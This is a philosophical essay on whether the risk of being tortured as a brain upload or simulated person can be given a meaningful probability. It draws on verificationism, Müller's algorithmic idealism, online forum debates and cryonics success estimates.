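# Whether There Can Be a Probability of Being Tortured in a Simulated or Uploaded Future

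## What is being asked, and the dilemma about asking it

Mind uploading is a proposed way of moving a person's mind into a computer. A machine would scan the brain closely enough for a program to reproduce its workings, and somebody would then run the program. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Supporters mostly present uploading as an escape from death, but some people fear that a person copied into a computer, or rebuilt in one, could be tortured there, possibly for much longer than a human life lasts. They tend to ask how likely this is. Some people answer with a number, high or low. Others refuse to give one because they consider the question philosophical and think no fact would settle it.

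An upload, also called an emulation or em, is a running computer copy of a particular person's brain. The copy has to be running because a scan stored on a disk presumably feels no more than a frozen brain does. A simulated person is any mind that exists inside a computed world, whether or not it was copied from somebody. An upload living in a virtual house is therefore also a simulated person, but an upload that steers a robot around a real house arguably isn't. A character whom a programmer invented from scratch could be a simulated person, if it has a mind at all, without being an upload.

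### Four scenarios

The fear attaches to several quite different stories, and they need different things to be true.

One route to an uploaded future begins with cryonics, the practice of storing a dead person's body or brain at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can help. The blogger John Danaher has described the usual sales pitch: a patient with six months to live pays a company to keep the body at −196 °C until a cure exists, and the company's successors then thaw and treat it. In the version relevant here, a future technician scans the preserved brain instead of thawing it and runs the result as an upload. The patient agreed to the storage, perhaps a century earlier, but has no say in who runs the program or what they do with it.

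A thief could copy the file of someone who willingly became an upload and lives well as one. The writer Gwern thinks that even in a stable society where uploads are common, people would kidnap or hack them for interrogation, slavery or torture. MileyCyrus, a user of the forum LessWrong, imagined a blackmailer who threatens to torture someone's copies until that person hands over their property, and a partner who leaves after a quarrel and takes a copy. The original upload might never find out about the theft.

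In reconstruction, a later AI builds a mind to fit whatever records a dead person left behind, such as letters, recordings and medical records, without a scan or a preserved brain. The AI has to make up whatever the records leave open, so the likeness is most in doubt in this scenario. In Scientific American (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers found nothing to be scared of in uploading after death. He compared it with sleep, because we lose consciousness every night and each waking is a little like the start of a new person, yet we count that as surviving. If so, he said, "reconstructive uploading will also be good enough." He meant this as reassurance, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears torture, because a person who survives as the copy could also suffer as the copy.

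In the last scenario, the worried person and the world around them are already simulated, so no copying is involved. Whoever runs the simulation could change it for the worse. The simulation argument, the best-known reason for taking this seriously, starts from how many simulated people there may be compared with unsimulated people.

### Two senses of "coherent"

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is as confident that it will rain tomorrow as that a fair coin will land heads has a credence of 0.5 in rain.

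The word "coherent" causes trouble in this debate because people apply it both to questions and to credences. A question is coherent if it has a definite subject and a possible answer. "How many grains of sand are there in the Sahara?" is coherent, although nobody will ever count them, but "What lies north of the North Pole?" is not. Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, so that a credence of 0.3 in rain goes with 0.7 in no rain. Someone can have incoherent credences about a coherent question, such as credences in rain and no rain that add up to 1.2. They can also assign 0.3 to "I will really go on as the upload" and 0.7 to "something else will replace me" when the underlying question makes no sense. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion described below raised this objection to that pair of options, calling the request for their probabilities "a fundamentally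 confused question", and showing that the numbers add up to 1 would not answer that objection.

### An argument about estimates

The discussion was headed *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the title of a paper by the philosopher Nicholas Agar. The paper appeared in November 2011, and the person who opened the discussion called it new, so the exchange most likely dates from late that year. Agar (2011) set aside the metaphysics of uploading and asked whether uploading would be prudent. He thought not, because nobody can eliminate the risk that the program has no mind, or has one that belongs to somebody new, so that the original person has died. Danaher, whom the opening post quoted at length, thought this risk was difficult to weigh because "we have no figures to plug into the relevant equations", and people would dispute any figures that someone did supply.

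That difficulty became sharper when the discussion turned to torture. A participant brought up Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies for what they would experience as aeons. rwallace, in *All of rwallace's Comments + Replies*, objected that the same reasoning would apply to a sadist who kidnaps people today. NancyLebovitz replied that she could reasonably estimate her risk of being kidnapped or arrested and then tortured, but that there was far less information about the torture of uploads. There might never be any, because she doubted that anyone could monitor computers closely enough.

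Another participant quoted this back and asked what estimate we should make if we can't make a reasonable one. They answered that a poor estimate is still an estimate, and that the prior, the credence a person holds before the evidence comes in, already accounts for how poor it is. They were not sure this always works, and asked for correction. They applied this reasoning to a free upload that was certain to succeed, which they would decline for fear of not liking the result. They justified this by giving a good and a bad outcome equal credence, and thought an equal split had an advantage over agnosticism because it at least leads to a conclusion.

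This conclusion is shakier than it looks, because an equal split favours declining only if the bad outcome is worse than the good one is good. The commenter also admitted to having found the justification "perhaps after the fact", which suggests that the fear came before the number. Someone who replied in the thread added that a credence of 0.5 in a coin one has good reason to think is fair is very different from a credence of 0.5 in the outcome of an election in a country about which one knows only the candidates' names. They put the uncertainty in the election estimate at about ±0.3, but doubted whether even that figure was reasonable, since someone familiar with the country might have a good idea who would win.

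Elsewhere in the thread, rwallace granted that the torture of uploads was possible, in the weak sense that anything not self-contradictory is possible, but thought it irrational to base decisions on it without evidence that it was at all likely. An anonymous commenter answered that there was no evidence that it was unlikely either. rwallace replied that a person should be indifferent in such a symmetrical situation. The anonymous commenter asked for actual data, saying that without it the two were "just bickering over unjustifiable priors", and withheld judgment.

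One person had no estimate to offer, another made one anyway, and a third, the anonymous commenter, declined to. The commenter did not say that the question is meaningless, and withholding judgment doesn't imply it, since someone can withhold judgment about the number of grains of sand in the Sahara and still be sure that there is a number.

### The dilemma

A more general dilemma underlies the exchange. Either some possible observation would bear on the question or none would. If none would, a world where the answer is yes looks the same to everybody forever as a world where it is no, and it becomes hard to say what the person asking wants to know. If some observation would, this is a question about the world like many others, and answering it requires looking for evidence, which armchair reflection can't replace. In either case, a person who hopes to arrive at a probability by thinking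 hard about the question has made a mistake.

The puzzle is a good one, but it depends heavily on the word "possible". NancyLebovitz's point about monitoring concerns what outsiders are likely to find out. If somebody is torturing an upload on a private machine, the torturer knows, the upload knows (if it is conscious), and an investigator who seized the hardware and understood the program might work it out. Secrecy of this kind doesn't make a question empty. Criminologists deal with it whenever they estimate crimes that nobody reported.

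Advice to look for evidence is also incomplete. It leaves out what to believe in the meantime, which is what the commenter with the equal split was asking. Someone deciding this year whether to sign up for cryonic storage can't wait for statistics on how people treat uploads.

### Three questions in place of one

"How likely is it that I will be tortured in a computer?" combines at least three questions: whether minds will exist in computers and anyone will torture them, whether any of those minds would be me, and whether I am already one. Revival from storage, theft and reconstruction all depend on the first two. The simulation scenario depends on the third, together with a guess about what the simulators will do. It doesn't depend on the second, because a person who is already simulated could be tortured without being copied.

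Whether such minds will exist and suffer is a third-person question, meaning one that a complete description of the world would answer. The dilemma is fairly easy to resolve here, because observations would bear on the question and people should look for them. Participants in the *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* thread complained about missing data but still argued about the question in an everyday way. One said that a digital file is much easier than a human body to steal, move and hide from the authorities. Another answered that computing power able to simulate a million person-years would be very valuable for other purposes, so using it for torture would mean giving those up. rwallace added that the first uploads would need a supercomputer the size of a large building. People make forecasts from considerations like these, although none of them yields a number.

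Whether anyone will torture uploads is also a much broader question than whether anyone will torture a copy of a particular person. rwallace saw no reason to think that kidnapping and torture would vanish in the future, but found no evidence that they were likely to happen to a given individual. These positions are consistent, and most people hold both about kidnapping today.

One part of the third-person question does resist observation, and it is the part that Agar's argument turns on. If a program that imitates a brain has no experiences, nobody can torture it, whatever it prints on the screen. A complete description of the world would have to include the experiences in order to settle this, and how an outsider could establish them is a matter of dispute. (It follows that Agar's worst case and the torture case cannot both be true of the same upload, if the worst case is that the program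 has no mind.)

Whether the upload would be me is a first-person question that may stay open even after someone has described the world in full. Two people could agree on all the facts, including that the scan was accurate and that the upload is conscious, remembers my childhood and insists that it is me, and still disagree about whether I have survived. There is no obvious further test, because the upload would say the same things either way. A contributor to the thread asked how anyone would rule out that minds vanish undetectably within hours of birth and that others replace them. The charge of emptiness therefore has some force for this part of the original question. The same contributor compared the rival views of the mind to definitions that a person adopts or doesn't, and thought it senseless to attach probabilities to them. An opponent replied that even formal proofs in mathematics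 carry some risk of error, and that nobody is entitled to put the risk at zero where experts disagree as much as they do about minds.

The disagreement affects how people calculate their own risk. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.01 (an invented figure) that somebody will one day torture an upload made from their brain. To get the risk to themselves, they multiply it by their credence that the upload would be them. A person who is certain that an accurate copy is the same person multiplies by 1 and gets 0.01. A person who is certain that it is someone else multiplies by 0, but may still care about the upload as they would about a stranger or a child. A third person, undecided, multiplies by 0.5 and gets 0.005. That result makes sense if there is a fact about identity that the person doesn't know. If there is only a choice of definition, neither the 0.5 nor the 0.005 measures anything,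 though the original 0.01 is unaffected.

"Am I one already?" fits neither pattern well. It is a first-person question too, since I could have a full list of all the minds in the world, simulated and otherwise, and still not know which was mine. But unlike the question about copies, which may have no definite answer, this one seems to have one, because either a computer is producing my surroundings or it isn't, and no choice of definition changes that. Observation could in principle help answer it, for instance if the simulators announced themselves. But a good simulation would reproduce ordinary experience, so the advice to gather evidence is not much use here, and a person who wants a credence has to get it some other way or go without one.

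## The view that the question has no meaning

Some people refuse to put a probability on being tortured in a computer because they think the phrase doesn't describe any way the world could turn out. This is a stronger objection than saying the evidence is poor. On this view, neither a credence of 0.3, nor a credence of 0, nor "I don't know" is an appropriate answer. People who hold it also can't reassure anyone that the torture won't happen, because that claim would be meaningless too.

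The usual support for the view is verificationism, the doctrine that a factual statement has meaning only if some possible observation would bear on its truth. Lewis (1934), in *Experience and meaning*, described it as a challenge that philosophers had pressed increasingly over the previous thirty-five years. The challenger asks "What do you mean?" and accepts only an answer in terms of experience. On this view, a speaker who can't specify what observations would verify a claim hasn't made a factual statement.

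Lewis thought the demand too restrictive to build a philosophy on. Schlick, in *Meaning and verification* (1936), answered him on behalf of the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers he had founded. In his example, a friend asks to go to a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England. Every word is familiar and the sentence has the form of a wish, but nobody could grant it until the friend explains what would count as "three times as blue". Schlick thought that philosophical difficulties mostly come from sentences like this, where people know all the words and so assume they know the meaning. His remedy was the slogan "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." He took as his model Einstein, who explained what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time by describing an experimental method of finding out whether they do.

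### Testable in practice and testable in principle

Schlick held that a meaningful statement must be verifiable, but that nobody needs to have verified it. When people asked him how anyone could verify a statement about the future, he replied that waiting is a perfectly good method. He therefore rejected the kind of reasoning a crude verificationist would use here, that talk about what will happen to uploads in a few centuries is meaningless because nobody can check it.

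He also distinguished two kinds of possibility. Something is empirically possible if it doesn't contradict the laws of nature, and logically possible if one can describe it without breaking the rules for the words. Only logical possibility matters for meaning. When he wrote, nobody had seen the far side of the moon, but a statement about it was meaningful because one could describe what a person there would see or touch. It would have been meaningful even if the laws of nature ruled out the journey. "Rivers flow uphill" is also meaningful, though false. But "The child was naked, but wore a long white nightgown" has no meaning, because the ordinary rules for "naked" give the combination no use.

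This makes verificationism much more permissive than its reputation suggests. Missing data, private servers and the distance of the future can make a question unanswerable in practice, but on Schlick's account they can't make it meaningless. He also held that when a sentence is meaningless, the speaker is always at fault and can fix it by giving a rule for using the words. So anyone who calls the torture question meaningless has to identify a word in it that nobody has given a rule for.

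### Survival of death

Philosophers have argued for much longer about a very similar question, whether anyone survives death. That question is also about a future experience that the living can't inspect, so a reader who knows verificationism only as an attack on metaphysics might expect verificationists to dismiss it as meaningless.

Schlick thought that the question of survival after death had meaning. He set aside never-ending life, which might be meaningless because it involves infinity. He said that he could easily imagine watching the funeral of his own body and continuing to exist without one, so survival was an empirical hypothesis, and the method of verification was "Wait until you die!" Lewis had objected that no scientific experiment could disprove it. Schlick replied that one can at least describe phenomena, far more convincing than anything reported from séances, that survival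 would best explain. He admitted that no negative result would refute the hypothesis, but said that this was true of many others, especially those that people adopt for reasons other than strong evidence.

Hick (1960), in *Theology and Verification*, worked out the lopsidedness in more detail. To defend the claim that statements about the Christian God are factual, he needed a criterion for factual statements in general. His criterion was that the universe must differ, in a way that can be experienced, depending on whether the statement is true or false. For private facts such as pains and dreams, only the person who has them needs to be able to experience the difference. He took verification to be the removal of rational doubt from somebody's mind.

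A claim can be verifiable without being refutable. Hick's mathematical example was the claim that three sevens in a row occur somewhere in the decimal digits of pi, which is in fact true. If they occur, someone may find them, but if they don't, no amount of calculation will show that. The claim that people survive death is also verifiable but not refutable, though for a different reason. A person who has conscious experiences after dying, including a memory of the death, has verified it. If death is the end, nobody will be left to discover that the claim is false.

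He illustrated the point with two travellers on the same road, one of whom thinks it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. They expect the same things around each bend, and nothing that happens on the way shows which of them is right. Their disagreement is still real throughout, because one of them will turn out to have been right.

The historical parallel therefore supports the no-meaning view less than one might expect. Uploads would also be easier to investigate than departed souls, since they would run on hardware. But Schlick and Hick showed at most that survival is the kind of hypothesis that could be true. Neither estimated how likely it is, and their arguments don't provide an estimate.

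### The same asymmetry applied to torture

If the claim that somebody will one day torture an upload made from my brain is true, somebody will find out, even if only the torturer and the victim. But there may be no date on which anybody could show that it is false, because the torture could still happen later. Hick noticed that predictions with a deadline are an exception. A well-informed historian in 2200 could refute the claim that somebody will torture such an upload before 2200.

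The first-person version has no such historian. I will find out if I wake up in a computer, but I will never get confirmation if I don't. This asymmetry may explain part of the fear's hold on people, but it doesn't affect the probability. The same asymmetry applies to the claim that I will wake up in a computer and be handed a slice of cake.

Adding "forever" reverses the asymmetry. A victim could never verify that their torture will never end, because at any moment they would have lived through only a finite stretch of it, but the end of the torture would refute the claim. Schlick's doubt about never-ending life applies here too. A verificationist therefore has some reason to question whether "forever" has meaning here, but no reason to question a very long finite time.

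### Whose pain it would be

The word most likely to lack a rule is "me". Schlick discussed it through the sentence "I can feel only my pain". On one reading, "my" refers to a particular body, and the sentence reports that I feel pain only when that body is hurt. This could have been false, since we can imagine a world in which I feel pain whenever somebody hurts my friend's body. On the other reading, any pain I feel counts as mine whatever happens, so "my" adds nothing to "I feel pain". His general rule was that "my" has a use only where replacing it with "his" or "your" would describe a different possible state of affairs.

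Once a scan has destroyed M, people can agree on every fact about an upload and still argue over whether it is me. Under the rule, "I am in pain" and "somebody just like me is in pain" differ in meaning only if someone in the argument can name an observation that could be made in one case but not the other. Even the upload can't find one by looking inward. On this analysis, there is no hidden answer to discover, because people learned the word "me" in a world where each person had one body and have not yet decided how to use it in a world where that isn't so.

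Hick imagined three similar cases. In the first, a man vanishes from a meeting in America and an exact replica, with all his memories, appears at a meeting in Australia. In the second, the man dies, leaving a corpse, and the replica still appears. In the third, the replica appears in another world with its own space. He argued that in each case the man's colleagues, or the man himself, would have good reason to count the replica as the same person. But he described this as extending the normal use of "same person", which is a decision about words, even if it is a sensible one. Once the colleagues who fly to Australia have checked the replica's fingerprints and memories, they have nothing further to find out.

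His third case shows the gap most clearly. Mr. X wonders whether he died or merely recovered from his illness, and he settles the question when he meets people he knows to be dead. Meeting them is good evidence about where he is, but it is no evidence that he is Mr. X rather than a replica who remembers being Mr. X, since a replica would meet the same people.

Schlick's treatment of survival has a similar gap. He imagined outliving his body, but a few pages later he tied the meaning of "my" to a body. "Wait until you die!" works as a method only if the person who waits is also the person who finds out, and he gave no rule for deciding whether they are the same person once the body is gone. Theories of personal identity are attempts to supply such a rule. The verificationist holds that the question has no answer until people adopt one, and that the answer then follows from the rule and ordinary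 facts.

### Aaronson's test for the simulation question

People ask the computer scientist Scott Aaronson every month or so whether he believes he is living in a computer simulation. In *On whether we're living in a simulation* (2024), he replies by asking whether they mean a simulation he could hope to learn more about by examining the empirical world.

If they don't, Aaronson puts the matter very low on his list of worries. He suggests that it belongs to a theological discussion much older than computers, and doubts that it makes a relevant difference whether God is dreaming him or a machine is running him in Python. If they do, he wants to hear the evidence. An error message across the sky would shift his view, though he doesn't expect one. Short of that, physicists can investigate how hard the known laws of nature are to simulate, and they are making progress. For example, theories that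 distinguish left-handed from right-handed particles are difficult to put on a grid. But Aaronson concedes that even discovering physics that no computer could reproduce wouldn't settle the matter, because a larger universe with equally uncomputable physics could be running ours. A reader of his blog added that the simulators could notice when somebody had found a glitch, rewind, and fix it.

Chalmers, who shared a panel with Aaronson, objected that the question has meaning even if nobody inside a simulation could ever answer it. If we run a simulation with people in it, we can see that they are in a simulation, whether or not they can tell. The same must then hold for us if somebody is running us. Aaronson replied that he would at most call a question without any consequences "pre-meaningful", meaning that he neither accepts it as meaningful nor rejects it as meaningless, and is willing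 to hear an argument that it means something. He said that a question is meaningful to everyone if it has a consequence either for how we should live or for what we should expect to see.

Chalmers has the stronger argument here, at least against a strict verificationist. Schlick required only that one can describe a verifying observation, and one can describe seeing the simulation from outside. Aaronson's test is still useful for sorting out what people are afraid of. The claim "I am in a simulation and its operators will torture me" passes the test because, unlike "I am in a simulation and everything will go on as before", it gives people something different to expect. It passes even though present observations may not help decide whether it is true.

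### A patient's "non-question"

In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller (2025) tries to answer the strongest form of the charge that the question is meaningless. He begins with a story set in 2048. A dying patient has signed a contract with a company called AfterMath, which will scan the patient's brain shortly after death, destroying the body in the process, and simulate the patient in a simulated world a few days later. The frightened patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a physicalist who believes that all facts are physical, laughs and calls this "a non-question". The patient already knows that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a simulation later, so the doctor can't see what is left to be uncertain about.

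Müller accepts much of this. No third party could test the answer by scanning thousands of people and counting how many really woke up, because every simulated person would say that they had. He calls such cases private experiments, because only the person who undergoes one could learn the result. The question about waking up also differs from ordinary questions containing the word "I". A patient who asks "Where am I?" can replace "I" with a name and an ID number and let a nurse look up the answer, but rephrasing the question about waking up in this way leaves only the facts that the doctor has already listed.

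He uses the name Restriction A for the underlying problem that physical theories do not, and sometimes cannot, yield joint predictions for what all observers will experience. A person can therefore know all the physics and still have no basis for expecting one experience over another. For example, if a machine destroys the original person and produces several copies with different futures, giving each copy an equal chance requires an extra principle that physics doesn't contain, even though the equal split may seem natural. The principle is also hard to apply if the copies appear at different times, or if there are infinitely many and each differs slightly from the one before.

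For the case of several observers, he supports his view with a thought experiment from quantum physics. Two observers each measure a sealed box with another observer inside. If the results match the predictions of quantum theory and two plausible assumptions hold (roughly, that distant choices don't affect what happens here and that the experimenters choose freely), then no single probability distribution can cover what all four observers see.

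Müller accepts the restriction when there are several observers but considers it a defect to be repaired when there is only one. He argues that a person can consent to the scan and see what happens, that some experience will follow, and that something must determine which experience it is. He finds it absurd that nothing can be said about what the person should expect.

The doctor can reply that everybody already knows the upload will have the experience. The dispute is over whether that experience will also be the patient's, so Müller's argument assumes that there is a further fact to determine. Müller presents a choice between holding that "What should I expect to experience next?" sometimes has no answer, as "Are viruses alive?" may have none, and assuming that it always has an objective answer and trying to build a theory that gives it. He chooses the second partly because people will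 one day badly need guidance. That need is a good reason to look for a theory, but it isn't evidence that there is a correct one to find.

### A law about what happens next

The theory has two postulates. The first is that a person at a given moment is a pattern of information, which Müller calls a self state, and that everything one can infer about their past or future depends on that pattern alone. The second is that each self state is followed by another at random, with objective likelihoods that match the predictions of a universal method of induction, which extrapolates from past regularities and works in a very wide range of possible worlds.

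The mathematics comes from algorithmic probability. Take an idealised computer $U$ that can run any program, and choose its program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The probability that it prints a given string $x$ is

$$m(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum covers every program $p$ that prints $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. A particular program of 10 bits comes up about once in a thousand tries, and one of 20 bits about once in a million. Strings with a short description are therefore much more probable than strings without one. A million zeros need only a short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program that lists them.

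Solomonoff induction, a method built on this idea, predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. After $n$ ones in a row, the probability it assigns to a zero falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for most values of $n$. If a computable process generates the sequence, the predictions almost surely converge on that process's true probabilities, even though the method never identifies the process.

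Müller treats induction, usually understood as a way of guessing what the world will do, as the law that determines what happens to a person. In his simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of zeros and ones, and the next state is the same string with one more bit. He argues that this law agrees with ordinary physics in ordinary situations because a person's memories contain enough regularity for good induction to recover the physics around them.

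On Müller's view, what I should expect next does not depend on how many copies of me exist. Suppose a million simulated people share my present state of mind and only one unsimulated person does. Someone who reasons by counting would conclude that I am almost certainly simulated. Müller says that I am the pattern all of them have in common, so there is no fact about which of them I am, and what I should expect depends on that pattern. He applies this to Boltzmann brains, hypothetical brains that form by chance from the random motion of matter, complete with false memories. Even if they outnumbered ordinary brains by 10<sup>100</sup> to one, he argues, a person should expect life on Earth to carry on as usual.

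On this law, a sadist who ran a million copies of an upload instead of one would not make the original person any more likely to wake up as one of them. The copies might still suffer, however. Müller imagines an operator who watches a simulated woman, Charlie, and drops a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The interference makes her world more complicated to describe, so Charlie will probably go on experiencing the old world without a rabbit. The operator now sees a different subject, which Müller calls a probabilistic changeling, who remembers Charlie's past and is as conscious as she was. If the operator put a torturer there instead of a rabbit, the changeling would presumably suffer as much as Charlie would have.

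Müller tentatively answers that the dying patient may well experience the simulated world if it is simple, but that a paradise tailored to their needs is probably too complicated. He sums up the advice to the patient as "be hopeful". A hell designed for one victim would presumably be too complicated as well, but this is limited reassurance, since a simple world can contain plenty of suffering.

### What is untested

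Müller calls the truth of algorithmic idealism an unlikely assumption. He has proved several results for the bit model, but he considers that model preliminary because nobody in it can ever forget anything, and he is still working on a replacement. His conclusion about simulations rests on an informal argument and has not yet been proved rigorously. He hopes a better version will reproduce some of the distinctive statistics of quantum experiments, which would be a real test, but so far he has only a sketch of how it might do so.

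Ordinary experiments can't test the theory, because he built it to agree with existing physics in ordinary laboratory situations. Private experiments aren't much better. If somebody wakes up in a simulation that the law makes improbable, they may take this as a refutation, but a changeling would have the same memories and draw the same conclusion. We also can't use the law to calculate a probability for an actual patient, since nobody has a complete description of a person's self state and algorithmic probabilities are in general not computable. And although he wants to predict what a person will observe, he leaves aside what matters most to somebody asking about torture, which is whether the experience will involve joy or beauty, or be conscious at all.

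His work shows that the patient's question could have an answer even if physics doesn't settle it, because one can write down a precise law that would answer it. Nobody yet has a reason to believe that this law, rather than some other, is true.

### Objections to verificationism

A familiar objection is that verificationism is meaningless by its own standard, since no observation seems to bear on the claim that only verifiable statements have meaning. Schlick's reply was that he wasn't proposing a theory, only describing how people give meaning to statements in science and daily life. Critics can dispute that description, because many people seem to understand Chalmers's question about simulations before they have any idea how to test it. If the verificationist instead offers the criterion as a recommendation, others are free to decline it.

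Scientific laws cause a second problem. "All copper conducts electricity" covers every piece of copper there will ever be, and nobody can check them all. According to the course reader *Logical Positivism*, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer rejected the demand for conclusive verification as too restrictive and required only that some possible sense-experience be relevant to whether a statement is true. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) left open whether to state the criterion in terms of verification, confirmation or testing.

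The weaker criterion is more plausible, but it is hard to rule out any question with it. Müller, for a different purpose, describes a contrived theory on which the patient wakes up in the simulation if and only if the hospital room was below 30°C during the scan. Anyone who accepts that theory can answer the patient's question by measuring the room's temperature during the scan. With a suitable extra assumption, then, almost any observation becomes relevant to almost any question. The verificationist needs to say which extra assumptions are legitimate, which is hard to do without first deciding which questions are meaningful.

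There is also a dispute about whose observations count. If only outsiders' observations count, the question of whether an upload feels pain may be meaningless. But the question of whether other people feel pain may then be meaningless too, and hardly anybody is willing to accept that. If the sufferer's own experience counts, as Hick allowed for private facts, the question about the upload's pain is meaningful, but nothing so far distinguishes my pain from the pain of somebody exactly like me.

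### What the view can dismiss

Verificationism gives no one a reason to dismiss the question of whether minds will exist in computers and whether anyone will torture them. The question easily counts as meaningful by Schlick's permissive standard and by Hick's, so neither standard supports refusing to discuss it because it is "philosophical."

The view is strongest when applied to the question whether the upload would be me, asked once all the facts about the scan, the program and its experiences are fixed. One can reject verificationism as a general account of meaning and still think that this question has no rule for answering it, because nobody has said what would make the difference between the upload being me and being someone else. If Müller's law were true, the question would have an answer. Anyone who dismisses the question also can't take comfort in saying that the victim would be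 someone else.

On this view, the question "Am I already simulated?" is meaningless only if the answer would make no difference to anything that anyone could observe. Chalmers's point about outsiders suggests that this is almost never the case. Müller calls the bare claim "I am actually contained in a simulation" meaningless, but for reasons that come from his own theory, and he too accepts that it is meaningful to ask what the person will experience next. People who fear what simulators might do to them are asking about their future experiences.

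## The view that it is an ordinary forecast

On this view, whether anybody will torture an upload made from a particular person's brain is a forecasting question, separate from the question of who the upload would be. The answer depends on what technology people build, which institutions control it, and what the people running it want. Forecasters estimate the risk of a war or of an accident in a new kind of power station, often with no record of the same event, by working out what would have to happen first and looking for evidence about each part. They could estimate the risk of torture in a computer the same way, though the estimate would be very uncertain. People who hold this view think that those who call the question philosophical have not yet tried to estimate the risk.

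It is hard to say what a probability means when nothing like the event has happened, and this is true of forecasts about any new technology. So it is no special reason to refuse to estimate the probability of being tortured in a simulated or uploaded future.

### Four steps multiplied together

Take the route that runs through a scan of the brain. Somebody has to work out how to copy a human brain into a computer ($C$). The information in this person's brain has to survive until then ($S$). Somebody has to run the copy ($R$), and whoever runs it has to keep it in lasting torment ($T$). The probability of all four is

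$$P(C)\times P(S\mid C)\times P(R\mid C,S)\times P(T\mid C,S,R),$$

where the bar means "given". The forecaster estimates each factor on the supposition that everything before it has already happened, so the steps don't have to be independent of each other.

The inputs below are illustrative. They show how the arithmetic behaves, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Step | Low input | High input | High divided by low |
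|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a human brain is feasible | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| This person's information survives | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Someone runs the copy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Whoever runs it keeps it in lasting torment | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 |
| All four | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |

None of the inputs looks outlandish, yet the results differ by a factor of 100,000. Most of the gap comes from survival of the information and from torment, which contribute a factor of 50 each. Feasibility and the running of the copy contribute only 40 between them. Two people who agree on those last two inputs could therefore still give estimates that differ by a factor of 2,500.

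The chance that the information survives also varies greatly from person to person. It is close to zero for someone who is cremated and whose brain was never scanned, which leaves only the more doubtful possibility of reconstruction from letters and recordings. It is much higher for someone with a paid-up cryonics contract. So no single probability applies to everyone who has the fear.

If someone can't choose between the columns and gives each an equal chance, their overall credence is the average of the two results, about 1 in 200. The low column hardly affects this figure. Even someone who gives the high column only a 1% chance ends up at about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the low result. To defend a figure like 1 in 10 million, a person has to be very sure that the pessimistic inputs are wrong, and it isn't obvious how anyone could be that sure.

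### Estimates of cryonics

The nearest thing to a precedent is cryonics, whose customers and critics have spent years estimating how likely it is to work. Jeff Kaufman wrote *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011) while deciding whether to pay about $300 a year for it. People at LessWrong meetups had told him the chance was 1 in 2, while a friend whose opinion he respected guessed less than 1 in a million. Neither side gave reasons, so he couldn't tell who was more likely to be right.

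He listed 31 ways to fail, from a mistake in the paperwork to a lack of interest in his brain, and gave each a probability, assuming that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. Together these gave an 86% chance of failure in the freezing, 80% in the storage and 93% in the revival, which he expected to happen in a computer. His overall odds of success were 1 in 567. Four of the 31 entries were labeled "other". Without them his odds would be about 1 in 150, so problems he couldn't name reduce the odds by nearly a factor of four.

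In December 2012, Kaufman went through 24 similar questions with five people from a LessWrong meetup. Each person settled on an answer before hearing anyone else's. The overall probabilities in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) range from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,500, and Kaufman's was the lowest. Answering the questions separately showed where much of the disagreement lay but didn't resolve it. Asked how likely it was that current methods fail to preserve everything that matters, the others gave answers from 0% to 60% and Kaufman gave 95%. That answer alone makes his overall probability 20 times lower than an answer of 0% would. He had become more pessimistic after reading a neuroscientist's comment that freezing distorts the membranes at synapses, the junctions between neurons, and irretrievably destroys information about how strongly the neurons connect.

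The best argument for the method is that it identifies disagreements a laboratory can investigate, such as one about synaptic membranes. Two people who compare only their estimates of "1 in 2" and "less than 1 in a million" have nothing to discuss. Kaufman also didn't need much precision, because he thought he would sign up at odds of 1 in 33 or better, and both 1 in 567 and 1 in 1,500 fall well short of that.

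In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who supports cryonics, puts the probability of success much higher, at 85% or more. He assumes that the patient is preserved reasonably well and that the molecular technology needed for repair arrives, and he excludes dystopian futures. Most of the remaining risk is that dementia has already destroyed the patient's memories. Merkle is estimating something narrower than Kaufman is, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Merkle's figure is especially unhelpful to a person who fears torture, because he leaves out the futures in which a torturer might be in charge.

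Small changes of wording also matter a great deal on Metaculus, a site where volunteers post forecasts. *What is the probability of cryonics working?*, an essay from about 2023, reports two of its results. A group of 436 forecasters gave a collective answer of 5.8% to the question "If you die today and get cryonically frozen, will you 'wake up'?" Another question asked whether anybody who had spent more than a year in storage would be revived or emulated by 2200, and 56 forecasters gave 58%. These answers are compatible because the second question requires only one success among everyone stored, while the first concerns a particular person.

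Kaufman's 1 in 567 is not a ceiling on the chance that somebody runs some version of him, because he was estimating whether he would get what he paid for. An emulation that had lost most of his memories would be a failure from his point of view but might still be able to suffer. Early attempts at revival could also go horribly wrong without any malice. Kaufman counts a ban on running people in simulation as a failure too, but a ban would mainly remove the operators who obey the law. Multiplying his figure by the chance of torment given revival, using the illustrative 0.001 and 0.05, gives between about 1 in 570,000 and 1 in 11,000, but this could understate the risk because it leaves out these cases.

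### Risk given revival and overall risk

People who discuss bad revivals often quote a frightening proportion without saying what it is a proportion of. One participant in an online debate about cryonics imagined 1,000,000 timelines. Somebody revives him in 1,000 of them, and the future is terrible in 700 of those. If he is revived, his risk of a terrible future is 700 out of 1,000, or 0.7. His overall risk of being revived into one is 700 out of 1,000,000, or 0.0007. Both figures are correct, but anyone who mistakes the 0.7 for their overall risk overestimates it by a factor of a thousand.

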